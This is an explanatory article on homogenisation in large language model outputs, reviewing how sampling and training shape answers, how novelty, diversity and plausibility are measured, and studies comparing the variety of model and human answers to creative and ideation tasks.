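# Homogenisation and the trade-off between plausibility and novelty in large language model outputs

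## What do novelty, diversity and plausibility mean for a model's answers?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Many of the requests they receive have no single right answer, such as requests for a café name, a story plot or a way to raise money. Models tend to return the same few answers to such requests. Researchers call this homogenisation, meaning that outputs resemble one another more than those in a stated comparison set do, such as a set of answers from people.

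Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, and comparisons to a river dominated the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, put almost the same request to 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. The river metaphor is apt and easy to understand, and a person might well offer it too. The sameness shows only when someone reads many answers together, so describing it requires separate terms for single answers and sets of answers.

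### How a model produces an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the token after that. The process repeats until the draw lands on a marker that ends the answer. Because of the draw, the same question can produce different answers on different occasions, and a setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities beforehand. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the probability of a whole text of T tokens is a product:

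P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Suppose, with invented figures, that after the words "Time is a" a model gives "river" a probability of 0.8, "thief" 0.15 and everything else 0.05. Four in five answers will then be about rivers, however they continue. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes the possible answers as a tree in which every token opens one branch and closes the others. Any exact wording of a long answer has a tiny probability, because it is the product of many numbers below one. The idea of a river can still be very probable, because thousands of different wordings express it and their probabilities add up. A typical answer, one that a model gives with high probability and that readers find familiar, is therefore usually an idea rather than an exact wording.

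The probabilities come from training. In its longest stage, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that came next in the training text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush and then drifts into an executive order, a gambling law and facts about the 2009 calendar, much as a scraped web page might.

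In instruction tuning, which comes next, the model still learns to predict the next token, but from examples of requests paired with good responses, so it learns to answer requests. Preference training then uses comparisons between whole responses to the same request, made by people or by other models in their place. It makes the preferred kind of response more probable and the rejected kind less so. Developers can do this by reinforcement learning, first training a separate reward model to predict the preferences and then training the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the ranked responses without a reward model. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same Llama base model, continues the prompt about 2006 with two sentences giving Bush's name and dates in office. Many recent models also receive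 further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

The training stages differ greatly in length. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step for a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are public. For the larger model, text prediction took about 47 days, most of them spent on some 5.5 trillion tokens, and all later training took about nine. The stages overlap somewhat because the developers deliberately mixed instruction examples into the last part of text prediction. Public intermediate versions still let researchers test one model after each stage and study where its answers start to become alike, as Fortier, Chen and West (2026) did in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*

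### One answer and a set of answers

Novelty is how much a single answer differs from existing or expected answers. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) measured the novelty of short stories by asking readers how novel, original and rare each one seemed. This measure therefore depends on what the reader has already seen.

The diversity of a set of answers is how much they differ from one another. Rios-Sialer treats it roughly as the average rarity of the answers, where an answer is rare if the model seldom gives it or anything similar. This measure depends a good deal on what counts as similar. A hundred answers that express one thought in a wide vocabulary are diverse in wording but not in meaning.

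A model's answers can be highly novel but not diverse. In an invented example, ten village committees each ask a model how to raise money for their library. Eight receive some version of a sponsored silence, in which donors pay for every hour that the whole village stays quiet, and the other two each receive a different idea. No committee has heard of its idea before, and each rates it highly for originality. Ten other committees come up with their own ideas without asking anyone. They choose ten different familiar fundraisers, such as a cake sale, a raffle and a quiz night, and rate them poorly for originality. Each set of ten answers contains 45 possible pairs. In the model's set, 28 of those pairs (62%) share an idea, while none do in the committees' own set. The model's ideas are therefore more novel but less diverse, though a committee that saw only its own answer could not tell that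 diversity was low.

Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the opening of Franz Kafka's "Give It Up!", in which a man lost in a strange town asks a policeman the way, and generated 100 continuations. In 50 of them the policeman tells him to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. In Kafka's own ending the policeman tells the man to give it up and turns away, and none of the 100 resembles it. All 100 would count as novel if novelty meant only not copying the training data, which is why Xu and colleagues find that definition too narrow. A reader who sees one continuation may find the bakery a nice touch, but a reader who sees many will notice the repetition. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why earlier studies disagreed about whether models write creatively.

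Diversity is not always desirable. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, points out that a question such as the capital of France has one correct answer, so variation is an error. Some requests need both consistency and variety. Dhingra argues that when a person asks how to manage severe chronic pain, a model should converge on the medical facts and safe dosages but vary the treatments it presents. Homogenisation is a concern where many answers would be acceptable. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model concentrates its probability on one or a few of those answers.

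### Probable, plausible and feasible

A "likely" answer can be one that is probable, plausible or feasible. Its probability is a number that the model computes, its plausibility is how realistic and fitting it seems to a judge, and its feasibility is whether it would work in practice. The three tend to go together because people mostly write about things that make sense to them and more or less work, and a model learns this pattern from their writing.

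Probability, plausibility and feasibility do not always go together. Suppose a model advises a committee to apply to a national fund for rural libraries. The answer is probable and the committee finds it sensible, but the fund closed last year. Suppose instead that the treasurer proposes selling a valuable old map from the library cellar. This is feasible, but a model with no information about the map would give that answer almost no probability. In factual questions, the gap between plausible and true is called hallucination, which Dhingra describes as content that sounds plausible but is wrong or unsupported.

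Doshi and Hauser built a usefulness score from readers' ratings of how appropriate a story was for its audience, how feasible it would be to develop into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to do so. The readers were members of the public, and nobody tried to publish the stories, so a score like this measures plausibility, even though one of its items is labelled "feasible". It may be a fair guide to which stories would work, but only a trial could establish that.

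### One model and several models

Jiang and colleagues separate repetition within one model from similarity between models, and either can occur without the other. If one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief, each repeats itself completely but their answers never match, so a user who wants a different metaphor can switch models. If both models draw evenly from the same list of twenty metaphors, neither repeats itself much, but switching brings no new ideas. Jiang and colleagues found shared wording even between models from different companies. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

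### Measuring likeness with embeddings

Few researchers can compare thousands of answers by eye, so most of this work relies on embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and that model has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. One can think of each list as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The usual measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows a and b:

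cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line divides out the lengths of the arrows so that only direction counts. The score is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. For a set of texts, researchers either average the score over all pairs or compare each text with the average embedding of the others.

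The method takes little compute and works on any text, but it measures more than the similarity of ideas. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, all of which raise the score. Schaeffer and colleagues collected pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and the median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72. "Time is a river" and "time is a pickpocket" may therefore score as similar because both are short metaphors about time. A high score must be compared with a baseline before it can count as evidence of homogenisation.

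### People who write with models

Much of the interest in the subject comes from the finding that people who write with a model's help tend to produce work that readers rate more highly and that is more alike. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for young readers about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories on nine-point scales without knowing who had received help. Compared with the unaided group's stories, those from the group offered one idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness. Those from the group offered up to five scored 8.1% and 9.0% higher. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test, which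 asked for ten words as unrelated to each other as possible.

The aided stories were also more similar to the average story of their group. On a scale where identical texts score 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. The unaided stories spanned 8.1 points, so these increases were roughly a tenth of that range. The design may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because every request for an idea on a given topic sent GPT-4 the same fixed prompt. Writers who phrased their own requests might have received more varied ideas.

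Later work supports the direction of the result and suggests that the effect is modest. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found a small, statistically significant homogenisation effect that publication bias did not explain. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives a pooled effect of d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted piece is more similar to other people's work than about 63% of unassisted pieces are. The effect was stronger in tightly constrained tasks, such as finding solutions to a defined problem, than in open-ended ones, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the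 review also found a small effect in essays and artworks from outside the laboratory, though this finding rests on few studies.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) had 33 people list ideas, such as ways to make a stuffed toy more fun. Each person used ChatGPT for half the tasks and a deck of cards bearing cryptic creative advice for the other half. Different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT (d = 0.47, p = 0.038, which is weak evidence on its own), but each person's own list was about as varied with either tool. Anderson and colleagues infer that ChatGPT suggested similar ideas to different people rather than narrowing each person's thinking. People can notice and correct repetition in their own lists, but they cannot see other users' lists.

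## How alike are the answers, and what should they be compared with?

Much of the debate about homogenisation starts from the measurements of Jiang and colleagues, who tested models on real user requests. They took 37,426 short English requests to GPT-4 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and used GPT-4o to separate those with a single right answer from those with many acceptable ones. The 26,070 open-ended requests form a dataset called Infinity-Chat. More than half are for creative writing of some kind, and about 15% are for ideas. The main experiments used 100 requests that human readers had confirmed to be open-ended.

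Each of 25 models answered each of the 100 requests fifty times. The temperature was 1, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, and the software excluded only the least probable tokens at each step, which together held roughly 10% of the probability. In 79% of the sets of fifty answers, the average embedding similarity between pairs of answers was above 0.8. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the models. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models returned the same motto for a page about success and self-help: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Models from one company probably share much of their training, so this match is weaker evidence of agreement across the industry than the phrases that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had in common.

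Interpreting these scores requires knowing how often two answers that score 0.8 express the same idea, and how much people's answers to the same requests would resemble each other.

### One dominant metaphor and many rare ones

The metaphors about time are the best-known example in the study. Jiang and colleagues reduced each answer's embedding to two numbers so that they could plot all 1,250 answers, and saw two groups. The larger one compared time to a river and the smaller one to a weaver. They originally wrote that the answers formed just two clusters, but in the current version they more cautiously describe two visually prominent regions in the plot.

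The plot leaves out most of the differences between the answers. It uses principal component analysis to keep only the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained 2,150 of the original study's answers, from 43 of its models, and found that two directions accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. Answers that overlap on such a plot can be far apart in the full space. Clustering algorithms applied to the full embeddings gave no consistent number of groups. At the main settings, one found 4 and another found more than 40.

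Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, read each answer and record what it compares time to, which is more direct than using embeddings. A river appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 original answers, followed by a thief (4.5%) and anything related to weaving (3.3%). In the 750 answers from newer models, a river appeared in 80.5%, followed by a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%). These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offer several metaphors. A separate copy of the labelling model, which saw only the answers' text, named the main comparison in 100 random answers from each collection. It matched the first set of labels for all 100 of the original answers and 96 of those from newer models.

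Both collections therefore have one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, with no second cluster. The answers are more concentrated on a single idea than the original description suggested. The models do occasionally produce alternatives, though, and a differently worded prompt might make them more frequent.

### The effective number of ideas

A plain count of different metaphors would be a poor measure of diversity, because a metaphor that appears once would count as much as the river. The effective number of ideas takes the shares into account. It is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same entropy as the observed shares, where entropy measures how uncertain one is about which idea the next answer will contain. If pᵢ is the share of idea i, then

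H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective number of ideas = exp(H)

If 80% of answers compare time to a river, 10% to a thief and 10% to a weaver, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.64, and exp(0.64) is about 1.9. The answers are therefore only about as varied as answers split evenly between two metaphors. Three equally common metaphors would give exactly 3.

Very different sets of answers can have the same effective number. Three equally common metaphors give 3.0, and so does a set with one metaphor at 80% and twenty others at 1% each. It is therefore best to report the share of the most common idea as well.

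For the 750 newer answers, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an effective number of 6.2 when they counted every metaphor mentioned. It fell to 1.9 when they kept only the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85% of which used the river. The gap comes from 132 answers, all from five of the 15 models, that offered the user several metaphors to choose from. These lists give the user some variety, although 79 of them included a river. Both figures also depend on how finely one divides the ideas. They would be lower if "ocean" and "tide" were counted as "river", and higher if the river were split into several kinds.

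Homogenisation is easier to find in metaphors about time than in those about some other topics. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked for metaphors about eleven other topics, and had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea in samples of 100 answers per topic. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but only 23% of those about nature. The effective number of ideas was 1.6 for time and 4.9 for nature, so the same models can look very repetitive or moderately varied depending on the topic.

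### What counts as a high similarity score?

Most requests have no simple label like "river", so researchers return to embedding similarity and need a baseline for it. Jiang and colleagues found that randomly paired answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this and found a median of about 0.11. Such a pair might combine a blurb for an invented religion with an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Answers to the same request will be more alike than that simply because they stay on topic, whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues now describe the random pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

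Pairs of answers that give different ideas in response to the same prompt are a stricter baseline, and their median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 is close to the 0.8 threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% of these pairs scored above 0.8 when they used a language model to identify different ideas, and 32% did when they used an algorithm that grouped the embeddings. Among all same-prompt pairs in the original study, the figure was 61%, two to three times as high, even with min-p sampling, a method meant to increase variety.

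This excess is good evidence that many of the models' answers share an idea, but it does not show that they share ideas more often than people's answers would. The baseline is also made up entirely of model-written text, so any style that models have in common raises the baseline, and measuring by how much would require human answers.

Embedding similarity is also an unreliable guide to whether an individual pair of answers shares an idea. In Schaeffer and colleagues' labelled data, a pair that shares an idea scores higher than a pair that does not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

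Human judgements also suggest that embedding similarity captures likeness in meaning better than likeness in form. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat, with three ratings for each pair. The rank correlation between embedding similarity and the ratings of likeness in meaning was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised it to 0.61. For likeness in form, which includes length, lists and headings, the correlation was 0.14 and could have been due to chance. The raters also gave form some weight when judging overall similarity.

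Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts, using 25 measures of wording, grammar, layout and meaning. For each measure they worked out the average distance between answers from one model, between answers from different models, and between random answers to any prompts. They combined the three into a score:

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

A score of 1 means that switching models adds no more variety than asking the same model again, and 0 means that different models' answers are as far apart as random ones. With embeddings, the distance was 0.895 between random answers, 0.176 between different models' answers and 0.101 between repeated answers from one model, which gives a score of 0.719 / 0.794, or about 0.91. The score was only 0.34 for shared word sequences and about 0.1 for the stock phrases that open and close answers. Qiu and colleagues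 conclude that models say similar things in different words.

The embedding figure of 0.91 calls for some caution because the random pairs again come mostly from unrelated prompts, which widens the scale. If the baseline were an illustrative 0.3 instead of 0.895, to represent different ideas about the same prompt, the same two distances would give 0.62. The contrast between meaning and wording is probably real, but the models look more interchangeable at 0.91 than they would against a stricter baseline.

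### Comparisons with people

Models' answers need to be compared with people's because people have favourite answers too. The river has been a metaphor for time since at least the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. If four in five people also wrote about rivers, a model that did so equally often would accurately reflect what people write. The worry about homogenisation is that models' answers will replace more varied human ones, so it depends on how varied people's answers are.

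Comparing models' answers with human ones has become harder. Researchers usually recruit people online and pay them for each task, and some participants now paste in a chatbot's answer. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers to three prompts but left them out of their analysis because they suspected that most came from language models.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, took several precautions against this. They recruited 114 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and removed 12 who had answered suspiciously fast or failed attention checks. The remaining 102 people and 22 language models took three standard creativity tests. The first is to list creative uses for a common object, such as a fork or a pair of trousers. The second is to continue from a starting word with a chain of up to twenty words, each the next that comes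 to mind. The third is the test of ten unrelated words that Doshi and Hauser also used. Short, structured answers suit this comparison because models and people write them in much the same format.

Wenger and Kenett limited their statistical tests to seven models, each from a different developer, so that closely related models would not inflate the similarity. The table shows the average distance between two respondents' answers, measured as 1 minus their cosine similarity, so larger numbers mean more variety.

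| Test | Models | People | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

These differences are large, even though the models' individual answers scored about as high as people's on an automatic measure of originality. The p-values, some below 10⁻⁷⁰, overstate the certainty because the pairs of models are not independent observations. Seven models form only 21 pairs for each question, and each model appears in six of them.

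Wenger and Kenett also checked whether the models' answers were alike only in form. They reworded the request for uses until the models' answers were about as short as people's, then compared only single-word uses. The distances were now 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. The gap had halved from 0.28 to 0.14 but was still clear, so form may explain part of the original difference.

The human answers also seem reliable. Wenger and Kenett compared them with older ones that researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common. The older answers were somewhat more varied on the uses test and somewhat less varied on the other two, so the new participants probably did not rely heavily on chatbots. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), still concludes that models' answers resemble each other far more than people's do.

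Creativity tests are rather artificial requests. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with people's on 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages. The prompts and the human answers come from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, and each of 23 models answered every prompt fifty times. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people.

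The human figure comes from the same embedding model that gave 0.11 for unrelated prompts, so the two can be compared, and people who answer the same prompt also score far above that baseline. Most of the similarity between two models' answers therefore seems to come from the shared prompt, with models scoring about 0.09 higher than people. That difference is smaller than a score of 0.75 or 0.8 alone suggests, though Davey and colleagues found it in 12 of the 13 languages.

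Davey and colleagues also compared answers without embeddings, by measuring the share of four-character sequences in either of two answers that appear in both. The average was 27.5% for two answers from the same model and 13.3% for answers from two different people, so the embeddings did not create the difference between models and people. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', but cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the result.

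The evidence on different models is weaker, because Davey and colleagues made that comparison with only one embedding model and only on full-length answers. Most prompts also had only about three human answers. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. This may not reflect real diversity among the models, because some of the smallest ones produced incoherent text in languages such as Basque, which lowers similarity without adding ideas.

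*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found more mixed results when models answered as people from different cultures and rated emotions on a six-point scale. The average correlation between two models' ratings was 0.72, against 0.47 between models and the people whose answers they were meant to reproduce. The study also calculated an effective number of rating categories, using the same formula as for ideas. By this measure, two models matched or exceeded human diversity for friendly feelings when they answered as Mexicans or Chileans.

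### One-word answers from 105 models

When every answer is a single word, similarity can be measured without embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", and repeated each request eight times per model. Two answers counted as the same only if the words matched, apart from plurals and variant spellings. Oak made up 95% of all answers for a tree, hammer 95% for a tool and rose 92% for a flower. The most common word made up at least 80% of the answers in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

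The one-word limit does not explain the agreement in most categories. When Parikh removed it and took the first answer in each reply, oak still led with 95%. Names of people were an exception. Picasso was the most common painter under the limit, but Vincent van Gogh led when models could write freely, perhaps because the limit favours people known by a single name.

The models also do not simply choose the most common word. Asked for a vegetable, they answered "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" in only 4 of 828 answers, although "potato" is more frequent in ordinary text. Of the words the models gave in each category, the top answer was also the most frequent in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. If the models had drawn from those words in proportion to their frequency in text, the top answer would have made up 12% of answers on average, rather than the observed 63%.

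When models didn't give the most common answer, they still tended to agree on the alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and broccoli made up 83% of the vegetables other than carrot. A user who tries another model to get a different answer will usually get the same one, and otherwise will usually get the second most common answer.

To compare individual models, Parikh scored each answer as −log₂ of its share of all the other models' answers, with a small correction for words that no other model gave. Rarer answers therefore score higher. An answer that half of the others give scores 1 bit, and one that an eighth give scores 3 bits. The models' averages ran from 1.0 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.3 for Microsoft's Phi-4, well above any other model's. Claude, GPT and Gemini models mostly scored low, whereas models that developers had tuned to play characters tended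 to score higher.

Parikh compared the models with American undergraduates, using lists that psychologists had collected around 2004 and taking the first item each student wrote. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 shared categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For example, 31% of the students listed oak first among trees.

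These figures count eight answers from each model but one from each person. Parikh therefore also counted only each model's most frequent answer in the 14 categories with complete human data. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. At least one student had also given the model's answer in 92% of cases, but the models covered a much smaller part of the human range.

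The comparison is inexact because the students listed as many items as they could, while each model named only one, and because the shared categories lean towards those with an obvious typical example. The result also depends on which people are asked. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named their own, the United States, while the models were divided among Japan, France, Canada and others. People from one place can give more similar answers than models do when the question touches on something those people have in common. Students from twenty countries would presumably have given a much wider range of answers.

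### Are newer models more alike?

Newer models still give repetitive answers. In their more recent collection, Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model, consistent with the original study.

It is less clear whether different models are becoming more alike. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of models from 2024 to 2026, with one model from each family per year. Each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different families became more alike in whole-answer embeddings. But they became less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed, which included aspects of wording and how answers open and close, so a study that used only embeddings would have missed this divergence.

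In Parikh's study of one-word answers, successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tended to move towards the common answers. GPT-3.5, for instance, scored 2.06 bits and GPT-6.1 Sol 1.24. Claude models did the same until Opus 4.5, but several later ones moved away again, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. Once Parikh compared models of similar size, the overall trend across the six largest providers was too weak to distinguish from chance. A model can also depart from the common answer without giving more varied answers itself. Asked to name a cheese, Claude Fable 5 said gouda in all eight runs, while other models favour cheddar.

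## Are models' ideas less novel but more feasible than people's?

Some ideas are common because they work, so a typical answer can still be good. In three comparisons, judges rated models' ideas as less novel than people's but more plausible. Some of the differences were small, though, and other comparisons have found the reverse. The studies also measured plausibility in different ways, from whether an engineer could build a device to whether a student would buy a product.

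### Engineering designs rated by experts

Ma, McComb and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Design Generation Using Large Language Models*, had experts directly rate the feasibility of design solutions from GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4, and from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers' solutions had been collected by one of the researchers, Kosa Goucher-Lambert, and a colleague for a study published in 2019, before chatbots were common. Each source supplied 100 solutions to each of 12 problems. Two experts in design theory rated the 600 solutions to three of the problems, which were to design a lightweight exercise device for travellers, a new way to measure time, and a device that spreads a thin coat of powder over a surface.

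The experts scored each solution from 0 to 2 for feasibility, usefulness and novelty. A feasibility score of 0 meant that the necessary technology does not exist, and 2 meant that someone could build the solution as described. Usefulness ranged from off-topic to helpful, and novelty from a copy of something common to new and unique. For all three problems, GPT-3's solutions scored higher than the workers' for feasibility and usefulness and lower for novelty, with p < 0.01 in all nine comparisons. The scores for the workers' solutions were also more spread out.

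Some of the individual ratings suggest why. GPT-3's "handheld weighted bar for strength exercises" received 2 for feasibility, 0 for novelty and 2 for usefulness. One worker, asked for a new way to measure time, described a system of cords for keeping a dog in a yard, which received 0 for feasibility, 2 for novelty and 0 for usefulness. An answer that ignores the question is unexpected but of little use to a designer, so if many workers misread the task or hurried through it, their mistakes would have raised the human average for novelty and lowered the averages for feasibility and usefulness.

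GPT-3's low novelty scores partly reflect the low diversity of its solutions. The experts judged how unusual each solution was compared with both existing designs and the rest of its set. GPT-3 wrote its 100 solutions as one long list, and after the first few it often repeated an earlier solution with a different adjective or feature. Its novelty scores might have been higher if the experts had seen each solution alone.

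The two experts also agreed only moderately at best. Ma and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was above 0.41 for only four of the 18 combinations of problem, source and scale, and above 0.21 for the other 14. GPT-3's solutions were shorter and less detailed than the workers', which may have raised their feasibility ratings, because a bare description contains fewer parts that might not work. The direction of the result is consistent across the problems, but these ratings are not enough to establish its size.

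### Business ideas judged by a larger panel

*The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 and many more judges. The researchers ran a public contest for business ideas in the circular economy, which aims to eliminate waste by reusing resources. The contest paid $10 per entry and $1,000 for the best one, and the organisers said they welcomed "moonshots". It drew 310 submissions through the online marketplace Freelancer.com. The researchers kept 125 after removing blank, incomplete and off-topic entries, so answers like the dog fence should have had little influence here.

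GPT-4 received the same description of the contest. One of the researchers wrote the prompts, and in some of them also told GPT-4 to answer as someone with a particular job or as a named expert. Half of the GPT-4 solutions that judges later rated came from separate sessions with the same starting prompt. For the other half, GPT-4 wrote several solutions in one session and was asked after each one for a different solution to a different problem. The published paper calls the results human-AI solutions because of this guidance.

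The researchers randomly selected 54 human and 180 GPT-4 solutions and showed them to 300 people in the United States without revealing their source. These evaluators were not experts, but all had said they were interested in the circular economy, and each either had at least two years' work experience or had scored at least 60% on a short test of the subject. Each rated 13 solutions on five-point scales, which gave 3,900 sets of ratings, or about 17 per solution.

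The working-paper version by Boussioux and colleagues gives the scores for novelty and for value (the average of environmental and financial value). Business Data Solutions' summary of the published paper, *Boussioux, Lane, Zhang, Jacimovic & Lakhani — The Crowdless Future?* (2026), gives the scores for strategic viability and overall quality. Viability appears to correspond to a question about how likely a solution was to succeed and how well it would scale, so it is the closest of these ratings to feasibility.

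| Average rating, 1 to 5 | People | GPT-4, separate sessions | GPT-4, asked for different solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.504 | 3.301 | 3.470 |
| Value | 3.346 | 3.513 | 3.534 |
| Strategic viability | 3.194 | 3.236 | 3.315 |
| Overall quality | 3.292 | 3.345 | 3.461 |

The differences are all about a fifth of a point or less, and the difference in value is better supported than the one in novelty. When Boussioux and colleagues averaged each solution's ratings and compared the 54 human solutions with the 180 from GPT-4, the difference was clear for value (p < 0.001) but could have been due to chance for novelty (p = 0.116). In their main analysis, the novelty gap was 0.124 points (p < 0.001). That analysis used the 3,900 ratings separately and accounted for differences between evaluators and between the batches of solutions they saw, but apparently not for differences between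 individual solutions. The small p-value is therefore better evidence about these 234 solutions than about the ideas that people and GPT-4 produce in general.

The novelty gap also depended on the prompt. GPT-4's solutions from separate sessions scored 0.2 points below people's, while those from sessions that asked for different solutions scored about the same as people's and were just as valuable as the others. GPT-4's solutions were still 7.4 percentage points less likely than people's to receive the highest novelty rating, and those from sessions that asked for different solutions were 5.9 points less likely. GPT-4's solutions received the highest value rating about as often as people's. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an unusual human entry that proposed interlocking bricks made from foundry dust and waste plastic.

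Whether GPT-4's solutions were better overall depends on how one measures quality. The published paper reports that they scored higher on a separate question about overall quality. *Generative AI & Creative Problem Solving* (Boussioux, 2024), a set of slides from the same project, instead multiplies each novelty rating by the value rating. On this measure, people's solutions averaged about 12.3 and GPT-4's only 0.07 more, which is well within the margin of error. The overall quality ratings may also have favoured ideas with broad appeal, because evaluators earned an extra dollar each time their rating matched the most common one, which gave them a reason to predict what others would think.

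### Products that students might buy

The best idea matters more than the average one to a company looking for a new product, because the company can discard the rest. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, therefore looked at the top ideas as well as the averages. Their human ideas came from a 2021 course at an American business school, in which 50 students proposed physical products that college students could buy for $50 or less. The researchers drew 200 of these ideas at random and had GPT-4 produce another 200. GPT-4 produced half of its ideas from the students' instructions alone, and the other half after also seeing six highly rated ideas from a separate group of students.

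College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product, on a five-point scale from "definitely would not purchase" (0%) to "definitely would purchase" (100%). Each idea received about 20 of these ratings. A different panel rated how novel each idea was compared with other products they had seen, from "not at all novel" (0%) to "extremely novel" (100%).

| Source of ideas | Purchase intent | Novelty | Ideas in the top 40 for purchase intent |
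|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from students | 40.4% | 40.6% | 5 |
| 100 from GPT-4, instructions only | 46.4% | 36.7% | 15 |
| 100 from GPT-4, with six examples | 49.3% | 36.1% | 20 |

GPT-4 supplied 35 of the 40 most attractive ideas, although it and the students contributed equal numbers to the pool. Purchase intent varied about as much among GPT-4's ideas as among the students', so GPT-4's higher average also gave it more of the top-ranked ideas. The novelty gap of about four percentage points was statistically significant but small, roughly a third of the standard deviation among ideas. The six examples made no reliable difference to purchase intent or novelty.

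Purchase intent measures whether people say they would buy a product, not whether it is feasible. The instructions even said that a product did not need to be clearly feasible. One of GPT-4's ideas was a lightweight, portable chair with built-in storage that turns into a desk, a lounge chair or a bed. Students may well want such a chair, but the survey did not test whether a manufacturer could make it and sell it for $50. GPT-4's ideas appealed more to potential customers, though people do not always buy what they say they would. The result doesn't show that the ideas would be easier to produce.

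### Better ideas or better descriptions?

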